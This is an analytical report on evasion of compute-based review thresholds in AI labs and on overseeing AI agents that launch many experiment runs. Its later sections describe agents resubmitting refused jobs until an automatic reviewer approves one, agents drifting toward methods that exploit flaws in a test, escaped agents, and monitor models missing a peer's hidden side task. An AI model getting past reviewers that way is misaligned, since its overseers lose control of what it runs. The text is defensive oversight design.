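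Software could make the second reader practical. It can fill in the compute, parent model, dataset labels and network settings, so the researcher would only need to declare the purpose and the differences from earlier work. A person would then read only the declarations that conflict with the recorded facts or come close to a trigger. If those made up 5% of jobs, the reading would take 25 hours a week. If the reader and the researcher disagreed, the higher tier would apply until someone outside the team had reviewed the job. The random checks should concentrate on the other 95% of jobs, where a mistake in the software's rules would otherwise go unnoticed.

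## Splitting, relabeling and bunching below a threshold

Researchers can keep work in a low tier without making a false statement. They can split one project into several runs that each fall below a threshold, describe the work under a category that gets less review, or shrink a run to fit below the threshold. Long waits for committee review give them a reason to. But all three are also normal in research, so a laboratory that treated every case as evasion would accuse many honest people.

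### Three behaviors and their honest forms

Teams split work for good reasons, such as running a pilot before a long run, testing a change at several sizes, or restarting from a checkpoint after a failure. Reviewers should welcome some splitting, because a pause between stages lets them test the model before the next stage. But splitting defeats a threshold when reviewers see each part alone even though the parts together build one model or answer one question.

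Relabeling is possible because the same computation can fit several descriptions. The EU's count leaves out evaluations and exploratory research, so a developer near the threshold can benefit from using those labels. Inside a laboratory, calling work "product tuning" or "continuation of an approved run" might have the same benefit. Honest people will sometimes disagree about the right label, since a set of coding problems can be a test one week and reinforcement-learning tasks the next, and tuning a model to serve customers better may also make it more capable.

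Dean and Larsen list misclassifying capabilities research among the attacks on their accounting scheme that worry them most, and warn that it can happen without explicit deception. They would count any compute that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. Defining the work by its effect rather than its purpose makes it harder to choose a convenient description, although somebody still has to predict the effect. The "evaluation" label is easy to check, because a job that changes a model's weights was training if a later job loads them.

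Whether shrinking a run is a problem depends on the purpose of the threshold. If legislators want fewer very large models, they get the result they wanted when a company trains a smaller one. But when crossing the threshold only starts an inquiry, shrinking the run avoids the inquiry and may add little safety. Suppose a team cuts a planned run from 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 9.5 × 10²⁴ to stay below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. In the earlier scaling-law formula, with α at 0.05, this raises the removable part of the loss by only about 1.2%. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, the team can make up for the missing compute in about seven weeks.

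### Four routes below a legal threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four techniques that could give a developer a highly capable model while keeping its training compute below a legal threshold. They looked for gaps in the EU's AI Act, the US executive order of October 2023 and California's vetoed SB 1047, and did not accuse any developer of exploiting one.

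The simplest technique is to keep training a model that is below the threshold and call the extra work fine-tuning. The executive order did not specify whether fine-tuning compute counted. Pistillo and Villalobos would count it only once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate." They would exempt smaller amounts partly because fine-tuning is so common. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

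They derive the 15% from a scaling law in which loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15. They take a 2% fall in loss as the smallest improvement that is clearly more than noise. To achieve it, a developer has to multiply the training compute by

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

which is an increase of 14.4%. Because the rule adds up separate rounds, a developer could not avoid it by splitting the work into sixteen rounds of 1% each. But the calculation assumes that fine-tuning works like more pretraining. The s1 experiment greatly improved a model's mathematics with less than a hundred-thousandth of its pretraining compute. The 15% rule would therefore catch disguised pretraining and miss much of the fine-tuning that should concern a reviewer.

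Developers can also reuse a model by having a new one learn from it. Distillation is the best-known form. In kickstarting, a trained agent demonstrates a task to a new agent, which may eventually surpass it. One kickstarted agent matched an agent trained from scratch after about a tenth as many training steps. In reincarnation, developers use earlier agents to speed up the reinforcement learning of a new one. Pistillo and Villalobos assume, as a rough upper figure, that reuse can cut compute by a factor of ten. In the comparison they plot, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than ordinary models, a factor of 2.5.

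A company could train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell a student model that falls below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed applying the rules to any student whose teacher exceeded the threshold. Five months later, the European Commission left the teacher's training compute out of the student's total.

In model expansion, developers add untrained parameters to a trained model and continue training. The enlarged model learns faster than a new one of the same size because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos cite compute savings of 20% to 76%. At 76%, a model that would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train from scratch takes 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission counts the compute used to produce any weights a developer starts from, so the enlarged model's total includes the original model's training. That total would still be lower than for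 an equally capable model trained from scratch.

The fourth technique is to use more inference compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute on each request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. They would convert the excess into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. This would be difficult to apply, because customers often decide how many attempts a model makes.

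Fine-tuning in installments is a form of splitting, and a developer who uses it to disguise pretraining is also relabeling. With the other three techniques, a developer can reduce training compute without reducing the model's capabilities by as much. A smaller compute figure is therefore weak evidence that a developer has complied with the spirit of a rule.

### How to measure bunching

The reason a run was small is rarely clear from one case, but a pattern may appear across many. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews a method of looking for an unusual concentration of cases at a threshold, which economists first developed to study how people respond to taxes. The threshold may be a notch, where the burden jumps, or a kink, where the burden starts to rise faster. A rule that sends every job above 10²³ FLOP to a committee creates a notch.

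The analyst first groups the cases by size and leaves out those near the threshold, where people may have adjusted. The analyst then fits a smooth curve to the remaining groups and extends it across the omitted range to estimate how many cases there would be without the threshold. Finally, the analyst measures the excess just below the threshold and the shortfall above it.

In this invented example, a laboratory sends jobs above 10²³ FLOP to a committee. It counts a year's jobs by size range, and the limits of each range are about 1.26 times those of the range before.

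| Size (10²² FLOP) | Observed jobs | Expected jobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0–5.0 | 101 | 100 | +1 |
| 5.0–6.3 | 88 | 90 | −2 |
| 6.3–7.9 | 83 | 81 | +2 |
| 7.9–10 | 121 | 73 | +48 |
| 10–12.6 | 31 | 66 | −35 |
| 12.6–15.8 | 46 | 59 | −13 |
| 15.8–20 | 54 | 53 | +1 |
| 20–25 | 47 | 48 | −1 |

Away from the threshold, each range has about 10% fewer jobs than the one before. If that pattern held, the range just below the threshold would have 73 jobs, but the laboratory had 121. Chance would typically move the count by eight or nine, so an excess of 48 is very unlikely to be random. The two ranges above the threshold together have 48 fewer jobs than the expected 125, a shortfall of 38%.

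The match between the excess and the shortfall is a clue to what happened, because each behavior changes the counts differently.

| Behavior | Jobs just above the threshold | Jobs below it | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | Fewer | One more for each missing job | Slightly lower |
| Splitting | Fewer | Two or more for each missing job, often well below the threshold | About the same |
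| Relabeling | Fewer | No change, if the count leaves out relabeled jobs | About the same |
| Declaring too little | Fewer in the declarations | More in the declarations | Unchanged in the logs |
| Abandoning the job | Fewer | No change | Lower |

In the example, researchers probably either shrank their jobs or declared too little compute. The scheduler's logs would show which.

Bunching can also have innocent causes. Teams like round numbers such as 10²³, and a manager may have given every team the same compute budget. The best test is to move the threshold and see whether the bunching moves with it. The method also assumes that the threshold affects only jobs near it. That may be wrong if teams face the same threshold every month. A team that keeps one run small may also start its next project from a smaller model, which would distort the curve far from the threshold.

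### Contracts, firms and mergers

Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform that let officials choose which companies to invite for contracts below certain values. After the reform, contracts bunched just below the new thresholds, and this manipulation was associated with a threefold increase in the probability that a contract went to a company with anonymous owners. Procurement officials often have to estimate a contract's value before they know the price. In the Czech case, their estimates determined how much competition they had to allow, much as a researcher's declaration of expected compute determines a job's review.

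French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007. They assumed that firm sizes would otherwise follow a power law, in which the number of firms falls by a constant proportion each time firm size doubles. They found more firms than expected just below 50 employees and fewer above, while US firms showed no such excess below 50. They estimated from the size of the distortion that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor.

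Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, also noted the many firms with exactly 49 employees. They modeled the rules as a one-time cost when a firm first reaches 50 employees, plus a continuing payroll tax. A review scheme can likewise require both one-time and continuing work. A team's first committee case may take weeks to write up, and later cases much less time, so helping teams with their first case might remove much of their reason to avoid the committee.

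Later research showed that much of the French bunching came from employers misreporting their size. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) found the peak at 49 in the sizes that employers declared in tax documents, but not in sizes calculated from individual workers' social security records. A large proportion of employers had manipulated the number they declared. Garicano and colleagues report that their results hold when they allow for evasion. Even so, if many firms with 52 workers declared 49, the peak overstates how many firms really stayed small. A laboratory that found bunching in declared compute should check the logs before concluding that its researchers had made their experiments smaller.

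Merging companies may be a closer parallel to AI developers, because the evidence covers large companies with expensive lawyers. US law requires companies to notify the government before a merger above a certain value. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40% more deals than expected just below the threshold. The contracts for these deals tended to give the parties more freedom to assign a low value. Afterwards, the profit margins and prices of the buyers and their competitors rose, which suggests that some of the deals that avoided review should have been reviewed.

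Exempting cases from review can also make them more common. In 2001 the United States raised its basic merger threshold from $15 million to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) found that investigations of newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors in that range became more common. A laboratory that raises its threshold should therefore expect more experiments of the kind it newly exempts.

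### Chips designed to fit export limits

The clearest case in AI is Nvidia's response to US export controls on chips. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded both a limit on processing power and a limit on the speed of data exchange with other chips. The second limit was 600 gigabytes per second, the speed of Nvidia's A100. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering China the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia followed it with the H800, a similarly modified version of the H100, which DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

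In October 2023 the government replaced the test of data exchange with stepped limits on processing power and on processing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368 on the official scale of processing power. The lighter controls began at 2,400 for most chips like it, and the strictest at 4,800. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limits, she would control it "the very next day." The government did not require licenses for the H20 until April 2025, and it agreed to let sales resume a few months later.

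Nvidia designed these chips openly to comply with the rules. The A800 lost some speed in large clusters but kept the A100's full processing power, so the first rule achieved little. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's processing power, which limits its use for training large models. But it has more memory than the standard H100 and reads it faster, which makes it good for running them. Even when everyone complies, a threshold's effect depends on how closely the measured quantity matches the danger.

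### Why no one can see bunching in training runs

No public data show training runs bunching below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, but there are so few models of this size that bunching would be hard to detect. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024 and none known to exceed 10²⁶. If three models a year would normally fall between 8 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a year's count would have to reach seven before chance became an unlikely explanation.

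Most developers do not publish exact compute totals, so outside researchers estimate them. If those estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two, only about one in eight of the models that belong in this narrow range below the threshold would appear there. The others would be scattered above and below the range, and the bunching would disappear from the estimates.

Official figures would be more precise, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures, without an independent technical way to verify them. As in France, bunching in such figures might come from how developers report compute rather than how much they use.

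Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ operations, the American threshold. A company might have this record because it was avoiding the threshold or because its algorithms were efficient. Anthropic has also argued for a lower threshold, which a company trying to stay below the current one would be unlikely to do. A laboratory with thousands of logged jobs could run the bunching test on its own records, but none has published the result.

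### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for splitting is to add up related runs. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and they must count a customer's transactions on the same day together. A laboratory could add up jobs when one uses another's weights or outputs, or when they are part of the same search for good settings. Deciding which jobs are related is difficult. If the rule combined everything a team did in a year, 2,600 ablations of 10²⁰ FLOP each would total 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP and go to the committee, although no model had used more than 10²⁰.

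Heim and Koessler consider it unnecessary and impractical to include post-training compute in a model's total, and say that doing so has no empirical basis because existing scaling laws relate performance to pretraining compute. That is a fair objection to using the total as a measure of capability. But a laboratory can still use the total to detect splitting, since it then only has to show that several jobs belong together.

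Outside a laboratory, there may be no single company that sees all the parts of a split experiment. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for cloud providers to track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a threshold. The providers would not need to see the customer's data or code. But a customer could spread the work across several providers, so the totals would be reliable only if the providers shared them.

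If each job inherits its parent's tier, a team cannot get a lower tier by continuing an approved model in small steps. However, this rule adds review to routine work on the best models, and it does not help when the runs have no common parent.

Counting all of a team's jobs over a fixed period together is simpler because nobody has to prove that the jobs are related. EU merger law, for example, treats transactions between the same parties within two years as one. But the time limit is itself a new threshold, and a team can get around a short one by waiting. A longer period makes that harder but lets harmless old work push new work into review.

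Gradual steps weaken the incentive to stay just below a threshold. Suppose committee review starts at 10²³ FLOP and delays a team by half a week, at a cost of $10,000. A team planning a run of 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP can avoid the whole delay by cutting its compute by 5%. If the delay instead rose smoothly with each doubling in size, from nothing at 5 × 10²² FLOP to half a week at 2 × 10²³, the same cut would save only about $350. The laboratory could approximate this by making the chance of committee review rise with size. Some large jobs would then escape review by chance, and the laboratory would have to draw only once per project so that teams couldn't resubmit until they escaped it. A few large steps would help less, since designers can still aim just below one of them, as with the H20, which fits just under the lower of two limits.

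Random audits work somewhat better against splitting than against other evasion, because each part gives auditors another chance to pick the project. If auditors check 2% of jobs, they have a 2% chance of picking an undivided project and an 18% chance of picking at least one of ten parts. If splitting saves the team $10,000, the penalty would have to exceed about $55,000 to deter it, even if auditors always recognized that a part belonged to a larger project. Penalties that large would also discourage researchers from reporting honest mistakes.

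Environmental law has long dealt with divided projects. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Ireland because its size thresholds did not account for the combined effect of separate projects. Ireland required an environmental assessment of peat extraction only above 50 hectares, and no peat project had ever undergone one. US courts have often asked whether each part of a project has "independent utility", meaning that it would make sense without the others. US merger rules use a test of intent instead, and disregard any arrangement that companies made to avoid notification.

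The environmental test suits a laboratory better because reviewers do not have to prove a motive. They can ask whether the team would do a given run if it could not do the others. But answering takes judgment and time, and researchers may not know whether a first result will justify a second run. Reviewers should apply the test only to groups of jobs already linked in the logs.

### Ten linked runs

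Suppose a rule requires review above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a team does ten runs of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. Together the runs use 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the threshold. Under the European Commission's counting rules, whether their compute is added together depends on how the runs are connected.

| Connection between the runs | Compute counted for the final model | Above 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| Each run continues from the last checkpoint | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes, from the fourth run |
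| Ten separate models, with one kept | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No |
| Ten separate models, with their weights combined | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes, once combined |
| Nine teachers and one student | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, plus generating any private training text | Only if generating the text takes more than 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

If each of the ten runs continues from the last, the European Commission treats them all as one model, even if the company releases it partway through. A company that planned all ten should estimate their total compute before the first run and notify the Commission within two weeks. If it decides on each run only after seeing the last result, the duty to notify arises when it can foresee the fourth run. An internal committee should follow the same rule and review the whole plan before the first run, with short tests after each stage.

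The other remedies are less certain to catch this plan. If the runs start a month apart, a rule that totals compute over three months never includes more than three of them, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A one-year total would catch them. Auditors who checked 10% of jobs would have about a 65% chance of picking at least one of the runs.

If the ten runs produce separate models to compare different data, the committee might still group them under the environmental test, because a comparison needs more than one run. But each model is trained with at most 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The committee could review the comparison once, in the tier for a single run, and review it again only if the team combined the models or continued training one of them.

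The nine teachers are the hardest case. None exceeds the threshold, so the student inherits a low tier, and its own compute is also low. Yet a student that learns a different skill from each teacher could be more capable than any of them. Adding up the compute from all ten runs would bring the project to the committee, but the total would not measure the student's capability. The committee would need to test the student against the best teacher in each risky subject.

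## When AI agents run the experiments

A researcher who plans ten linked runs can describe them all to a committee beforehand. An AI agent told to improve a training recipe might launch a thousand runs, choosing each one based on the results of the last and stopping when the score stops rising. The committee can't review these runs in advance because no list of them exists, and the person who gave the instruction may read only the agent's summary.

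Agents can also make runs smaller. Suppose a team has 10²³ FLOP a week for experiments. If its members have time for only 100 runs, the average run uses 10²¹ FLOP, the hypothetical laboratory's limit for unreviewed work, so a colleague would probably review many of them. If agents launch 100,000 runs with the same compute, the average falls to 10¹⁸ FLOP. Fewer than 100 of those runs can exceed the limit, so almost all of them go unreviewed under the same rules.

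### How much research agents do now

OpenAI estimates that its agents are finishing more research tasks without anyone stepping in. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The mix of tasks that researchers delegated also changed over that period, so some of the gain may come from better choices about what to delegate.

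*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. They are much better at monitoring experiments, which matters for review because an agent watching a run at night may be the only one able to notice early signs of trouble.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher's use of agents was worth $2,400 a day at the company's list prices in October, up from just over $600 in mid-August. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, and more than two-thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. These numbers measure only activity, and some researchers complained about the agents' judgment and "AI slop".

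People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. In the six months before OpenAI's September article, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Each intervention was also an informal review, because somebody had to look at the work. As agents finish more tasks without help, a laboratory loses those checks without deciding to remove them.

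Anthropic measured how much of its research and development AI performs, weighted by human working time. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, and IT之家 reports that none of the work was fully autonomous.

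To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude investigate how staff did them. A separate Claude model then rated how automated each one was. Outsiders can't repeat this, and a model may be a poor judge of its own contribution. Still, only very large rating errors could by themselves produce a rise from under 1% to 26%.

Anthropic also analyzed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August. A system that checks actions before they take effect blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 20,000. That figure measures how often the system intervened, not how many dangerous actions it missed. The 50 or so transcripts that people read each week come from a separate check made afterwards.

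Safety work accounts for 6% of Anthropic's research compute. Anthropic cautions that this share does not represent the whole safety effort, because safety research often needs less compute than frontier training. METR had planned to check the split between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through METR's work there.

### METR's estimate and the missing evidence

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's scores on its capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including other developers' models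 reduced the estimate to 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Tadepalli argues that compute for experiments explains more of the acceleration, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more of it. Allowing for that reduces AI's share to less than half. A limit on research compute would have a larger effect if such compute explains much of the acceleration.

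Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic's redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question either. Even the published trend depends on access to unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump.

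*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own policy's threshold for automated research. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in this assessment.

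Cotra also estimates how much faster researchers must work to double overall progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers need compute as well as labor to test ideas. If the two matter equally and compute does not speed up, labor has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. New ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra's rough guess is ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

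These numbers are uncertain, and a tenfold increase in useful labor may not lead to ten times as many experiments. But if researchers sped up by anything like that factor, a review team that kept the same size and methods would soon fall behind.

### The sum of many small chances

If each unreviewed run has an independent chance *p* of causing a serious problem, the chance of at least one problem in *n* runs is

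1 − (1 − p)^n

The table uses an invented *p* of one in a million (10⁻⁶).

| Runs | Chance of at least one problem | Time at 100 runs a week | Time at 100,000 runs a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | One week | Ten minutes |
| 10,000 | 1% | About two years | 17 hours |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 19 years | One week |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 192 years | Ten weeks |
| 5,200,000 | 99.4% | 1,000 years | One year |

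A laboratory that accepts a 1% chance of a serious problem each year could leave about 190 such runs a week unreviewed. At 100,000 runs a week, *p* would have to be about two in a billion to stay within the same limit. By the earlier sampling arithmetic, the laboratory would have to check more than a billion runs and find no problems to be 95% confident that *p* is that low. An exemption that looked safe when people launched the runs therefore needs a new justification when agents launch them.

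The formula assumes that one run's failure does not make another's more likely, which is doubtful when the same model writes and launches them all. Suppose agents work in batches of 1,000 runs that share code, so that either all the runs in a batch fail or none do. If each batch has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of any failure in a million runs is only 0.1%, compared with 63% if runs failed independently at the same rate. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but the batched failures would happen 1,000 at a time, and a laboratory that can contain one escaped agent may be unable to contain that many.

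A single fault can affect several pieces of work. In a harmless example, The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts the day after publishing them, because a sign error had undermined one argument and other work that depended on it. Agents can also affect one another directly, as they did by exchanging messages in the Hugging Face incident.

The value of *p* can also change. If a new version of the agent is ten times as likely to cause a serious problem, the weekly chance at 100,000 runs rises from 9.5% to 63%, even if every declaration looks the same as before. An agent that keeps whatever scores best may also drift toward methods that exploit a flaw in the test, so its thousandth run could be riskier than its first. A laboratory should therefore reconsider its unreviewed tier whenever it changes the agent or the number of runs grows.

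### A model as the first reviewer

At the earlier rate of three minutes each, reading 100,000 declarations a week would take about 125 people. Another model could read them all with little compute. If it has 100 billion active parameters and each declaration takes 3,000 tokens, reading one uses about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, less than a thousandth of what an average run used in the earlier example.

The difficulty is separating real alarms from false ones. Suppose 10 of the 100,000 runs are dangerous, and the reviewing model catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. People would receive about 1,009 cases a week, of which only nine would be dangerous. To stay within the committee's capacity of 20 cases, the model could wrongly flag only about one harmless run in 9,000. Anthropic's blocking system intervenes even less often, so such a low rate is achievable, but it is much less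 certain that a model can keep the rate that low and still catch nine dangerous runs in ten.

A reviewing model may also have trouble with an agent as capable as itself. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes tests in which one model reviewed another's actions and flagged signs that the other was pursuing a second task besides its assigned one. Accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. A laboratory that uses its best model to run experiments has no stronger one to review them, and a copy of the same model may overlook the same problems. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of dangerous jobs would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but still 10% if they missed the same jobs.

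Resubmission weakens automatic review further. After a refusal, an agent will often revise its request and try again, as it would after any error message. If each version of a dangerous job has an independent 10% chance of approval, ten versions give about a 65% chance that at least one is approved. The laboratory can reduce this problem by linking revised requests in its logs and sending the job to a person after a second refusal.

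Automatic review is still worth having because most of these runs would otherwise get no review, but people should check a random sample of its approvals.

### Limits on total compute

A limit on a project's total compute prevents an agent from using an unlimited amount on runs that are each too small to review. It also gives people a regular chance to look at the results, whenever the project needs more compute. A limit on the whole laboratory's compute addresses a different concern, the overall speed of AI development.

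Neither limits the number of dangerous runs very well. The earlier virology fine-tune took 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a weekly budget of 10²³ FLOP would allow 500,000 runs of that size. A tight budget might encourage agents to use smaller runs. The data, access and other triggers would still have to catch the dangerous runs.

A compute limit slows progress less if agents keep increasing the supply of labor. Progress would still be about 3.5 times as fast if labor rose tenfold and compute stayed fixed, according to the formula Tadepalli uses for labor and research compute. Cotra guesses that labor has risen that much at Anthropic. The laboratory would have to cut research compute to about 6% of its former level to cancel the whole speedup. The formula may exaggerate how far labor can replace experiments, in which case a limit would slow progress more.

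OpenAI has published evidence on what happens when a limit covers only some models. On August 7 it restricted work on its Astra model because the model might have critical hacking ability. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that the total allocation fell by only about 2%. Part of the shift may have had other causes, but researchers reported finding new uses for the chips. A laboratory that restricts one tier should therefore expect more work in the others and check that the reviewers for those tiers can handle it.

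IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes planning for this shift by first identifying which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, policy would encourage it to move compute and staff to serving customers and building applications, or to research that makes automation safer and society more resilient. Someone would have to verify that the company had moved them. Good logs would help, but Dean and Larsen list external compute among the loopholes that worry them most.

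### California's proposed cap on self-improvement

The Californian bill described earlier would limit the share of their compute that the five fastest-moving laboratories may use for self-improving AI, and a state office would adjust the limits each quarter. A fixed share allows more compute as a laboratory buys more chips. If the limit stays at 20% and a laboratory's total compute grows fourfold in a year, the laboratory may use four times as much compute for self-improvement by the end of that year. To hold the amount steady, the office would have to cut the share by about 29% each quarter, from 20% to 5% over the year. Quarterly adjustment makes this possible, though companies would presumably oppose every cut.

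How a cap defines self-improvement may matter more than the percentage it sets. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, asks what should count. Anthropic's August figures suggest that a cap would have restricted nothing there if the term covered only AI that develops its successor with no human involvement. About 26% of Anthropic's research and development would have counted if the term covered work that AI leads, and more than 90% if it also covered collaboration. These percentages measure working time rather than compute, so the state could not apply them directly, but they show that officials could make the same cap meaningless or very strict by changing the definition.

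Another difficulty is that the list covers only five laboratories. A sixth could speed up without limit until the state recognized that it belonged on the list, and current measures of speed come mostly from the companies themselves.

### Stricter tiers for runs that agents start

A laboratory could place every run an agent starts one tier higher than the same run started by a person, to make up for the loss of a researcher's judgment at launch. But sending 100,000 small runs to colleagues for a signature would recreate the workload the unreviewed tier was meant to avoid, and people who sign hundreds of requests a day will stop reading them.

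The rule also requires knowing who started a run. A researcher may ask one agent to investigate a question, and that agent may start several others that write and launch the jobs. The scheduler can record this chain, but not whether a person who clicked "approve" had thought about the job. A strict rule for agents would therefore give researchers a reason to put their own names on work they hadn't read.

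Reviewing the agent's assignment would take less time than reviewing every run. Before the agent starts, the researcher would declare the assignment's purpose, the models and data the agent may use, its access to other systems, and limits on total compute and the number of runs. Suppose a colleague approves up to 2,000 ablations on a one-billion-parameter model, with familiar data, no internet access and a total compute limit of 10²² FLOP over one week. The scheduler would start any job within those limits and stop any that falls outside them. If assignments of this size covered all 100,000 runs, colleagues would review 50 assignments each week.

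This resembles a standard change in software operations, except that an agent doing research does not repeat a known procedure. It may discover something in its 300th run that makes the next 1,700 more dangerous, even if it stays within every declared limit. The laboratory could require a pause after an unexpected jump in a test score, but it would have to decide beforehand which tests to run and how large a jump should trigger the pause.

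Researchers would tend to ask for broad assignments, because these would be the easiest to work under. A laboratory could start with narrow assignments and expand them gradually. For example, an agent's first assignment on a new question might allow 100 runs, and a colleague would read a sample of the results, as well as the agent's summary, before approving the next 2,000.
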